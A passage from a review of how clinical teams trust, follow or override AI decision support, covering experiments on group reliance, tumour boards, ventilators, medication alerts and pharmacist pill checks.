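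These figures assume two possible answers, equally skilled clinicians, and AI errors that are independent of the clinicians' errors. They also assume that the team votes, which hospital teams seldom do. If a senior doctor decides alone and ignores her colleagues, the team is right 80% of the time, and it does better if she defers to the weaker AI. Still, something like the voting result does occur in medicine. Natali and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists who individually performed worse than an AI could significantly outperform it as a group when they combined their readings by majority vote.

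### When clinicians already make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Three doctors on a ward round may have trained at the same hospital and read the same misleading referral letter, so they are often wrong about the same patients.

Suppose that in half of all cases the three clinicians reason so similarly that they give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. Their majority vote is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of cases, and deferring to the weaker AI would no longer lower their accuracy. If they always gave the same answer, the vote would be no more accurate than one clinician, and deferring would raise accuracy by the full five percentage points.

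A team whose members think alike therefore has less to lose by deferring to the AI and more to gain from an outside opinion. But if the AI's developers trained it on diagnoses made by similar doctors, it may fail on the same patients as the team, and its agreement would then be weak evidence that the team is right. A hospital could check for this by having clinicians record separate judgements on a few hundred cases, then counting how often they and the AI are wrong on the same cases.

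### How one answer spreads through a team

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected chat logs that show how AI advice enters a discussion. Small online groups of lay people had to agree on whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The groups saw an AI's prediction from the start.

Many groups began with that prediction, and some spent the whole discussion on whether it was reasonable. Some members reposted it so that nobody would overlook it. The same could easily happen in a hospital meeting, where people already talk more about what everyone knows than about what one person knows. Because everyone can see an AI's output on the meeting-room screen, the team may discuss it more than a daughter's remark that only a nurse heard.

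Other groups used the AI as a tiebreaker. In one, a member leaned towards predicting a new offence because the defendant had stolen a car, and another disagreed. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then offered to go along with whatever the others thought. A tiebreaker helped the team in the three-clinician example, but there it broke a tie after people had voted. In the chat, using the AI this way ended the discussion before anyone had tested the two views against each other.

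Conformity can also lead a group to reject the AI's prediction. In another group, one participant objected firmly that the defendant had first offended as a juvenile, and the other two quickly agreed to overrule the prediction. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member disagrees strongly. If so, whether a group is right to overrule the AI depends largely on whether its most confident member is right.

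Clinicians may also check less carefully because they assume somebody else is checking. Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse would each catch 70% of an AI's wrong recommendations when paying full attention. If their checks are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the errors would reach a patient. If each catches only 30% because they are relying on the other two, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% would get through, which is more than the 30% that one attentive person working alone would miss.

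It is less clear whether responsibility is diluted in this way. Chiang and colleagues asked participants to divide credit and blame between themselves, the AI and any teammates. After correct decisions, group members gave the AI more credit and themselves less than people working alone did, even allowing for the number of parties sharing it. After wrong decisions, group members and people working alone did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the AI or themselves. But how people assign blame is a poor guide to how carefully they checked before deciding.

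Advice can also lose its source at handover. Suppose an AI tool puts the probability that a confused patient has a urinary infection at 60%. A busy night doctor writes "likely urinary infection" in the notes. In the morning the ward doctor takes this for a colleague's diagnosis and repeats it to the pharmacist and the family. By noon four people seem to agree, but they are all relying on one uncertain AI estimate. Even staff whose trust in the AI is perfectly calibrated can't apply that trust to advice they don't know came from it. This risk is plausible, but its size is unknown. The simulations by Bienefeld and colleagues, for example, each covered a single emergency, so they could not have revealed it.

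### Rank and unequal trust

Clinical teams have a hierarchy, and whoever operates the AI has some control over what the others learn from it. Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*, built this into a randomised trial of GutGPT, a system for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Its predictive model estimates whether a patient will need hospital treatment, such as a transfusion, or will die within 30 days. Its chatbot answers questions about this risk and about American treatment guidelines.

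The risk model's threshold was set to catch 99% of high-risk patients. At that setting, it correctly cleared 46% of the low-risk patients in one test and 33% of those at a different hospital, so a team that always followed it would admit many people who could safely go home.

The trial had 31 participants (15 resident doctors and 16 medical students) in 12 teams of two to four. They examined a mannequin voiced by a gastroenterologist in another part of the simulation. In three cases they decided whether to admit, observe or discharge the patient, and in two they managed the treatment. Every team had a dashboard of risk predictions, and the researchers randomly chose which teams also had the chatbot.

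The most senior member of each team operated the system, while the juniors questioned the patient and gathered test results. Several juniors said afterwards that they had barely seen GutGPT's output. One said, "I let [the senior team member] deal with the model." This divides the work efficiently, but the senior doctor's trust in the AI becomes the team's. A junior who has heard only that the system recommends admission doesn't know how certain the recommendation was or what the senior doctor asked.

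Trust also varied with experience. Nine medical students described GutGPT as very helpful or as a source of expertise, compared with two residents. Some students likened it to a consultant or an attending, the senior doctor in charge, while residents more often called it a partner or team member. One student reported following its suggestions even against their own judgement. Half of the residents who led their teams said its recommendations had not affected their decisions.

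The researchers kept students and residents in separate teams, so differences within an ordinary ward team, which mixes the two, could be wider. Unlike in the three-clinician example, the effect of those differences would also depend on seniority. A student who silently copies the AI may not change the decision at all, but if the senior doctor copies it, the AI's answer becomes the decision, whatever the others think. A student in the trial expected to use the system more "if my attending wanted me to use it", so seniors may also influence how much juniors rely on it. Bienefeld and colleagues raise the possibility that a senior doctor will trust a junior more, or less, because the junior has been working with an AI.

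Rajashekar and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 participants in each arm for proper statistical tests, so they present their numbers only as trends. Their interviews, chat logs and usability survey make the trial a good source on how a team shares out the use of an AI, but it cannot establish whether teams with the chatbot treated patients better.

### Knowing what the AI knows

A team with good transactive memory knows which member to ask about what. When an AI joins the team, someone also has to know what information it has, what it can do with that information, and what it lacks.

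GutGPT's users often didn't know what the system could do. Some spent considerable time typing in patient details that it had already loaded from the records. Several asked it for the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of how dangerous a bleed is, which it could not calculate. Sometimes it just listed the score's components. An emergency medicine resident said that "we don't really know the right questions to ask it". Participants became more comfortable with practice, and they asked more questions per case in the later treatment cases than in the admission cases (3.9 against 2.4). The treatment cases also required more decisions, so practice may not explain the increase.

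Mistakes about what information an AI has can lead to overtrust or undertrust. A doctor who assumes that the system has this morning's blood test results may accept advice produced without them. Another may dismiss a sound warning because she thinks the system is using old results. In a team, one person may know about a gap in the AI's information while the others don't. A nurse may know that nobody has entered the patient's new allergy, but not realise that the doctor is relying on the AI to check for it.

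An AI can also lose a teammate's trust by leaving out information. In *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 126 young adults each worked with an AI or a human partner to write science articles about astronomy. Trust fell when the AI partner left out information, and communication and performance suffered as a result. Because the study used a writing task done in pairs, it only suggests a mechanism worth testing in hospitals.

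### Speaking up after consulting the ventilator

Bienefeld and colleagues ran the largest of these clinical team studies. They observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four, each treating a simulated patient with a heart attack, multiple injuries or septic shock. Everyone had worked with the AI, the adaptive ventilator Autovent, for at least six months, but the members of each team had never worked together as a team.

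An observer coded 9,850 acts from the recordings, including consulting the ventilator, consulting a colleague, proposing a new hypothesis and speaking up. Two intensive care doctors scored each team's clinical performance against a checklist of 29 to 34 items. The researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

Both halves performed each kind of act about equally often, so the researchers looked at which acts followed which. They calculated a z score for each pair of acts. A score above 1.96 means the second act directly followed the first more often than expected by chance, and a score below −1.96 means it did so less often.

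| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Consulting a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people often voiced a doubt right after consulting the ventilator. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that this is easier than contradicting a colleague on one's own authority, because the speaker can point to the machine and risks less embarrassment. They also warn that staff who get used to hiding behind the technology may keep quiet about doubts that may be just as valid but that no machine supports.

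The low scores after consulting a colleague could reflect turn-taking in conversation as much as any reluctance to disagree. The analysis counts only the very next act, and after a question to a colleague, that act is usually the answer. A ventilator's display, by contrast, shows its information at once, so the person reading it can comment next.

Splitting the teams at the median also causes problems. It labels a team just above the line high-performing and one just below it low-performing, although their care may have been almost identical, and it hides differences within each half. A significant pattern in one half but not the other also doesn't establish that the halves differ. As a rough check, if the two halves produced similar numbers of acts, the gap between 5.09 and 0.87 is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between 3.01 and 1.55 isn't. The evidence that better teams differ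 is therefore much stronger for speaking up than for new hypotheses.

The reported statistics also contain errors. The paper gives p = 0.012 for the z score of 1.55, which would make that result significant, but that z score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. The error is probably a misplaced digit. Some other p-values are also wrong (a z score of 0.87 should give 0.38, but the paper has 0.273), and the text calls the −1.92 result significant although it falls just short of the paper's own threshold. The z scores are safer to use, and the main finding about speaking up doesn't depend on the faulty p-values.

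The study cannot show whether the doubts were justified. The ventilator gave no deliberately wrong advice, and teams could reach the diagnosis without it, so there was no over-reliance or under-reliance to measure. The study also does not establish that consulting the AI made teams perform better, since skilled teams may make better use of every source they have. To test this, researchers could give some teams a ventilator reading that conflicts with the working diagnosis, make it right in half the cases, and record who objects and whether the others listen.

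### AI at the cancer meeting

A head and neck tumour board in Mainz, Germany, tried AI advice on 17 of its patients. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues ran two small language models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop so that no patient data left the hospital. Both are far weaker than the leading models. The board discussed each patient as usual and reached a decision before seeing the models' recommendations. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

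The board changed one of its 17 recommendations. It added an examination after one of the models flagged a second abnormality that a scan had shown. With so few patients, the true rate of changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. The case is still a good example of what an AI can add to a team, because the abnormality was already in the record and none of the specialists had acted on it.

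Board members also rated the advice anonymously. They judged gemma-3-12b's output potentially hazardous in 25 of 93 ratings (27%) and gpt-oss-20b's in 14 of 83 (17%). Several members could rate the same recommendation, so the percentages are of ratings, not patients. None of the potentially hazardous advice led the board to change a decision, but the procedure had made that unlikely, and specialists who see the advice first might behave differently.

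There are also hints of undertrust. In 28 of the 93 ratings, members thought that gemma-3-12b's output could improve the board's decision, and it is unlikely that all 28 referred to the one patient whose plan changed. The board may have left some useful suggestions unused, or members may have ticked the box for minor points that didn't meet the ethics committee's standard. Buhr and colleagues call the study exploratory and don't claim to have measured a clinical benefit.

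The Danish-led study *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction models in simulated meetings with teams at four colorectal cancer centres. Each team held four meetings. One ran as usual, one used a model that predicts a patient's risk, one used a tool that lays out the patient's data in a fixed structure, and one used both. The researchers compared the clinicians' risk estimates with the model's, then surveyed and interviewed the teams.

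Clinicians and the model sorted similar proportions of patients into each risk group, but their classifications of individual patients differed, especially for those at higher risk. Similar totals can hide this difference. If a team and a model each label 20 patients in 100 as high-risk, their totals match even if only ten patients are on both lists. Another 20 patients are then on only one list, and how they are classified depends on whether the team relies on its own judgment or the model's.

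The teams welcomed the tools, mainly because they expected more standardised care that depended less on individual doctors' views. They also insisted on being able to overrule a tool that missed a clinical nuance. These wishes are in tension because standardising decisions removes some of the independent judgements that let colleagues catch one another's mistakes, along with arbitrary differences between doctors, and if four centres follow one model, they will share its errors.

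The study's results are mostly about perceptions and don't establish that any of the tools led to better decisions. One author, Rasmus Sanko, lists an affiliation with Charlie Tango, a Copenhagen firm. That is a conflict of interest if the firm has a commercial stake in the tools, and a reason for an independent team to repeat the work.

### Do groups follow AI more than individuals do?

Two experiments outside medicine had opposite results on this question. Chiang and colleagues compared 93 people who worked alone with 233 who worked in 92 groups. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It was right on only 57% of the cases in the experiment.

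Groups gave the same answer as the AI in 73% of cases and individuals in 60%. When the AI was wrong, groups ended up agreeing with it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. When it was right, groups rejected its answer 24% of the time and individuals 37%. The groups were about as good as individuals at telling good advice from bad, but they followed more of both. The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals, not a significant difference. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, and groups and individuals had each followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the groups would have scored about 72% and the individuals about 61%.

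Small group sizes may have inflated the groups' reliance on the AI. The researchers planned groups of three, but so many people dropped out that 43 of the 92 groups had only two members. Every disagreement in a pair is a tie, and the AI is the obvious way to break it.

Natali and colleagues found less automation bias in groups. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, some working alone with an AI and others in teams of four. The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had written in advance. They made its first nine answers right, to win the students' confidence, and six of the last ten wrong. Teams were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and they finished with 75% to 79% of their answers correct, compared with 69% for individuals. Team members nevertheless reported significantly higher trust in the AI afterwards, so trust and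 reliance again did not rise together.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. In a logic puzzle, one student can demonstrate the answer to the rest, so a single correct member may be enough to get the group to reject an AI's wrong answer, but nobody can demonstrate whether a stranger will reoffend. The students also talked face to face, while Chiang's participants were anonymous crowdworkers who would never meet again.

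The difference in procedure may matter most. Natali and colleagues' students all wrote down an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Chiang and colleagues' participants saw the AI's prediction with the case. This affects both how participants behave and how over-reliance can be measured. Only Natali and colleagues could use the strict measure, because it requires participants' first answers.

Medical decisions include both kinds of problem. If an AI recommends penicillin and a nurse can point to an allergy in the record, discussion should work much as it did for the puzzles. Estimating whether a frail patient will survive an operation is more like predicting reoffending, and discussion may offer less protection.

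### Who goes first, the group or the AI?

Natali and colleagues also varied when teams saw the AI's advice. In both versions, members first answered the puzzle alone. "Group-first" teams then discussed it for a minute and agreed on an answer, after which they had another minute with the AI's advice. "AI-first" teams saw the advice before any discussion and then had two minutes to talk.

Group-first teams showed less automation bias but were more likely to keep their own wrong answers. Their final accuracy was 75%, compared with 79% for AI-first teams. Natali and colleagues suspect that agreeing on an answer first made teams less willing to change it. But the AI-first teams had twice as long to discuss the advice and had also been more accurate before seeing it (58% against 50%), so the order may not explain any of the difference.

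The results from the group-first teams show roughly how much discussion and AI each contributed. Combining the members' separate answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors. Discussion cut these to 32, and the AI's advice, with another minute of discussion, cut them to 19. The larger second drop fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that deliberation with peers boosts performance most.

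These findings come from only six teams by the paper's count, though the average numbers of women and men per team (2.71 and 1.28) and the statistical tests fit seven. With three or four teams in each version, one unusually stubborn group could have produced the result. This is too little evidence for a hospital to use in choosing an order, and the tumour board in Mainz held no AI-first meetings for comparison.

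Experts who answer before seeing the AI's answer can do very well, at least in a quiz. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams across 24 matches. On the collaborative questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI agents, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. This is a clear case of complementarity, because always choosing the better of the two agents, which nobody could do in practice, would have scored 78%.

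These teams over-relied on AI in 1.7% of cases, counting only those in which they abandoned a correct answer. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. Weaker teams tended to over-rely and stronger ones to under-rely. When the two agents disagreed, teams improved from picking the right one 27% of the time at the beginning to 75% later on. They had the advantage of learning the correct answers as they played, while a cancer team may wait years to learn whether its decision was right.

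### When several AIs agree

The quiz teams did much worse when one agent repeated their mistake. If the team's first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it, the team rejected the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. This resembles the false confirmation that pathologists experienced when an AI agreed with their wrong estimates, except that the quiz teams also had the correct answer on screen. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

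Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how agreement between AIs affected 348 people who made decisions alone. Participants predicted people's incomes, criminal reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered before seeing advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. Panels of three improved accuracy over a single AI by about three or four points on two of the three tasks, and panels of five did not improve it further.

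Agreement within the panel had a larger effect. On the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one of the three disagreed with the others. The other two tasks followed the same pattern. But a dissenting AI also made people less willing to accept good advice. They adopted the majority's correct answer 46% of the time, compared with 90% when all three AIs agreed. When panels of five split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy.

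There were only two possible answers, so when the majority disagreed with a participant, any AI that broke with the majority agreed with the participant. People may have held firm because an AI agreed with them, rather than because disagreement made them think harder. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't assign the disagreements at random. The AIs probably split more often on difficult cases, which could account for some of the difference.

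None of these experiments on groups and panels is clinical, and the one with AI panels had no human teams either:

| Experiment | People | When the AI's answer appeared | Main result on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 326 lay people, alone or in groups, predicting reoffending | With the case | Groups followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong |
| Natali and colleagues | 46 students, alone or in teams of four, solving logic puzzles | After each person had answered | Teams gave up fewer right answers for wrong advice |
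| Gor and colleagues | 23 expert players in nine quiz teams | After the team had agreed on an answer | Little over-reliance or under-reliance, except when an AI confirmed a mistake |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | 348 lay people deciding alone, with one, three or five AIs | After the person had answered | Unanimous AIs increased over-reliance; one dissenting AI reduced it |

A tumour board that consults several AI agents could face the same pressure from a unanimous panel. As with the three clinicians, the weight unanimity deserves depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose AIs that reasoned differently. Three agents built on the same language model may agree simply because they share its mistakes.

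## Medication advice

The staff who handle a drug order mostly see it one after another, unlike specialists at a cancer meeting, who discuss a patient together. A doctor writes the order, a pharmacist checks it, a nurse gives the drug and the patient takes it. Software can advise at each stage, so everyone after the doctor has to judge both the software and the people who have already passed the order on.

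### From the order to the patient

| Step | What the software may do | Overtrust | Undertrust | Check that should catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Suggest a drug and dose, warn of interactions | Accepts the dose without opening the latest results | Dismisses a correct warning unread | Pharmacist's review against the patient's results and drug list |
| Pharmacist | Flag risky orders, compare pills with a reference picture | Treats an order with no flag as safe | Releases an order despite a correct flag | Phone call to the prescriber, nurse's check at the bedside |
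| Nurse | Match the drug to the order, warn if a pump's rate is too high | Takes a match as proof that the dose is right | Silences a correct pump alarm | A look at the patient before giving the drug |
| Patient | Send reminders or answer questions through an app | Takes an unfamiliar tablet because the app lists it | Ignores a correct warning about a painkiller from the supermarket | A conversation with the nurse or pharmacist |

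Some of these checks compare the drug with the order, not with the patient. If the barcode on a syringe matches the order, the nurse knows the syringe holds what the doctor ordered, but the doctor may have ordered the wrong thing.

### A dose based on Monday's kidneys

In a hypothetical case, an 80-year-old man who weighs 72 kg comes into hospital on Monday after days of vomiting. On Tuesday evening, a scan shows a blood clot in his leg. An AI tool suggests about 70 mg of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, twice a day. That is the usual dose for his weight, but the kidneys clear the drug, so it can build up and cause bleeding if they fail.

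Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that accumulates in the blood when the kidneys slow down. A common formula for men is:

Clearance (ml/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dl)

For this patient, the formula for creatinine clearance simplifies to 60 ÷ creatinine. The hospital's rule is to give enoxaparin once a day instead of twice if clearance falls below 30.

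| Day | Creatinine | Estimated clearance | Dose under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.0 | 60 | Twice a day |
| Tuesday | 1.6 | 38 | Twice a day |
| Wednesday | 2.4 | 25 | Once a day |

The tool used Monday's result, but Tuesday's would have led to the same suggestion because 38 is still above the threshold. For the same reason, the hospital's separate kidney alert does not appear. But the man's creatinine has risen by 60% in a day, and creatinine lags behind kidney damage. One doctor interviewed for *Hospital physicians' reasoning and information needs in the diagnosis and prevention* explained that when a patient arrives in shock, creatinine may not peak until the second day. The man's kidneys are therefore probably working much worse on Tuesday than the formula suggests. Two of the 13 doctors in that study pointed out that dosing alerts use the absolute value when the trend might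 be more appropriate.

An overtrusting doctor assumes the tool has allowed for all this and signs the order. The pharmacist sees a normal dose with no alert and approves it. The nurse scans a syringe that matches the order. She has also noticed that the man has passed hardly any urine since the morning. This is the best clue anyone has, but the software has no record of it, and she may not know that it matters for the blood thinner. The pharmacist has the best chance of catching the error, by looking at the last few creatinine results instead of only the latest one. The doctor could have caught it if the tool had displayed the date of the result it used.

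On Wednesday the kidney alert finally appears, and it is correct. By then the doctor may have discovered that the dosing tool was using old results. Her overtrust on Tuesday may then turn into undertrust, leading her to dismiss the alert because she no longer believes any of the system's output about kidneys.

Acute kidney injury affects up to 18% of general inpatients, according to *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes*. Alerts help doctors adjust medication, but only partly. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarises an emergency department trial in which doctors failed to reduce the dose properly in 74% of cases without an alert and 42% with one. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* reports on a much larger trial of 5,060 hospital patients with acute kidney injury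 who were taking drugs that can make it worse. Doctors stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1% of patients with an alert and 55.9% without one. Over the next two weeks, 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the others got worse, needed dialysis or died, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Would a doctor stop an unsafe dose?

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how 38 intensive care doctors responded to an AI's dosing advice in a simulated ward. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a bedside monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the AI's doses, and chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's doses automatically.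 The researchers had written all the AI's advice and made it unsafe for two of the six patients.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 29% excludes such requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

The doctors stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so roughly four in ten of their interventions blocked safe advice. This doesn't necessarily show undertrust, because nobody knows the ideal doses for a patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. A doctor could reasonably object to a dose that other specialists considered safe.

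Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. After an unsafe recommendation, they looked at the AI's screen 37% more than after a safe one. They didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient to work out what was wrong. Perhaps they didn't need to, because they had just examined the patient and had their own dose to compare with the AI's. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanations will expose bad advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* similarly reports that explanations had very little effect on how concerned nursing staff were about patients.

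Doctors wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice, and junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). No senior doctor actually came, so the experiment cannot show whether the second opinion would have been right.

The nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about one of the unsafe recommendations. Doctors kept to their decision 95% of the time, but two junior doctors who had planned to stop an unsafe dose allowed it. Because the nurse followed a script, this result measures how well doctors resist pressure from a colleague. It is weak evidence of how often a real nurse who had noticed the lack of urine would save a doctor from a mistake.

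### Why so much of the bad advice failed

In written-case experiments, wrong advice often swayed doctors, even those trained to question AI. The simplest explanation for the difference from the simulation is that the simulation's unsafe doses were extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that when the researchers tested the cases on other doctors, they found 93% agreement on which recommendations were safe. Festor and colleagues accept that their definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. The enoxaparin dose would be a harder test because it is an ordinary dose that is wrong only for this patient.

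The procedure also favoured the doctors, who were working in their own specialty without time pressure and committed to a dose before seeing the AI's. The researchers had told them that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively. Asking doctors whether to stop a recommendation also suggests to them that it might need stopping, and software on real wards seldom includes that question.

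Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted. A doctor can refuse to let a machine give an extreme dose and still move her own dose towards it, just as the pathologists moved their estimates towards the AI's cell counts. In the simulation, doctors changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. By a measure equivalent to the weight of advice, unsafe recommendations did not influence them significantly less than safe ones. The simulation's main result counts only whether the doctor would have pressed the stop button, whereas a written-case experiment usually scores the final answer and so would count some of these changes as harm.

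The realism of the room may also have helped, since doctors might take more care with a patient in a bed than with a written case, but no one has shown that it did. Researchers could test this by giving similar doctors the same six patients and the same unsafe doses as written cases.

### One more false alarm

In the opposite case, the software is right and the doctor overrides it. A doctor orders a nitrate, a drug that widens the blood vessels, for a 61-year-old man on a ward with chest pain. The software displays a warning that he also takes sildenafil (Viagra) and that the combination can make blood pressure collapse. The doctor has seen this warning many times, always for men who had stopped taking sildenafil months earlier but still had it on their drug list, so she clicks "will monitor" and goes ahead with the order.

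The pharmacist sees the same warning with a reason beside it, and assumes that the doctor has spoken to the patient. The nurse sees neither the warning nor the promise to monitor, although she would have to do the monitoring. The patient took a sildenafil tablet last night, and twenty minutes after the nitrate he tries to stand up and faints.

The doctor may have been right to think the warning was probably false, but a ten-second question to the patient would have settled it. The pharmacist or the nurse could also have asked, but each had some reason to think someone else already had.

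Doctors sometimes put patients at risk by dismissing drug interaction warnings. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 such warnings that primary care doctors had overridden and judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. Of those 158, 28.5% put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% risked serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin), and 16.5% risked damage to the heart.

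### What an override rate can show

Staff override most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8%. Some hospitals report much higher rates for drug alerts of all kinds. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, or about 2,300 a day. Staff overrode 98% of them. Pharmacists saw more alerts than any other group.

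These override rates depend at least as much on the quality of the alerts as on doctors' undertrust. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who responded perfectly to those alerts would have overridden 93% of them, close to the 100% rate of a doctor who overrode them all without reading them and missed every real danger. The researchers chose types of alert that doctors often override, so 7.3% is too low for alerts in general, but wherever most alerts are irrelevant, a high override rate doesn't by itself show undertrust.

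The more useful figure is how often an override is right, and it varies enormously. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, compared 23 studies in which reviewers had mostly judged overrides against patients' records and guidelines:

| Type of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63% to 100% |
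| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |

(The abstract starts the range for kidney alerts at 27%, but one study in the review found 12%.) Doctors therefore seem to have good reason to dismiss most allergy alerts, but in some hospitals they wrongly dismiss most kidney alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found an equally wide range of inappropriate overrides for interaction alerts, from 3.2% to over 90%.

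Some of this variation comes from how researchers choose which overrides to review. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* took its 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and found 68.2% appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* drew 200 of its 300 overrides from the group that overrode most often. Such samples may make the average doctor look more careless than she is.

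Doctors who override an alert may also be delaying a decision rather than rejecting the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they did so, they were using the alert sensibly. But clicking "will monitor" takes only a second, and the follow-up may never happen.

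Habitually overriding alerts is still a danger. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, staff overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in a year, an average of 11 alerts per patient. They overrode 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening. Many of these overrides may have been justified, but the rate hardly changed with the severity of the reaction, which suggests that staff paid little attention to it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied on nurses' own reports from a single survey, so it can't establish that the alerts were the cause.

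When alerts are more specific to the patient, doctors accept more of them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings that appear when a patient's genes make certain painkillers riskier. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had one. If a patient has already taken a drug without harm, that is some evidence against the warning, though weaker evidence than it seems if the harm takes years to appear.

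The force of an alert also affects whether doctors follow it. In the hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54.2% and reminders about 1%. The doctors had no reason to trust one part of the system so much more than another, so an acceptance rate can reflect which alerts the software lets people ignore. A higher acceptance rate also does not guarantee healthier patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* calls the effect of interaction alerts on patients unproven, and only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan's team reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

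### Checking the bottle

After approving an order, a pharmacist still has to check that the bottle contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI. Half of the pharmacists used a "black box" AI, which showed only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched. The other half used an "uncertainty-aware" AI, which also showed a chart of the probability it assigned to each possible drug.

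The model is normally right 98.46% of the time. The researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough of its errors. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | Black-box AI | Uncertainty-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
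| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
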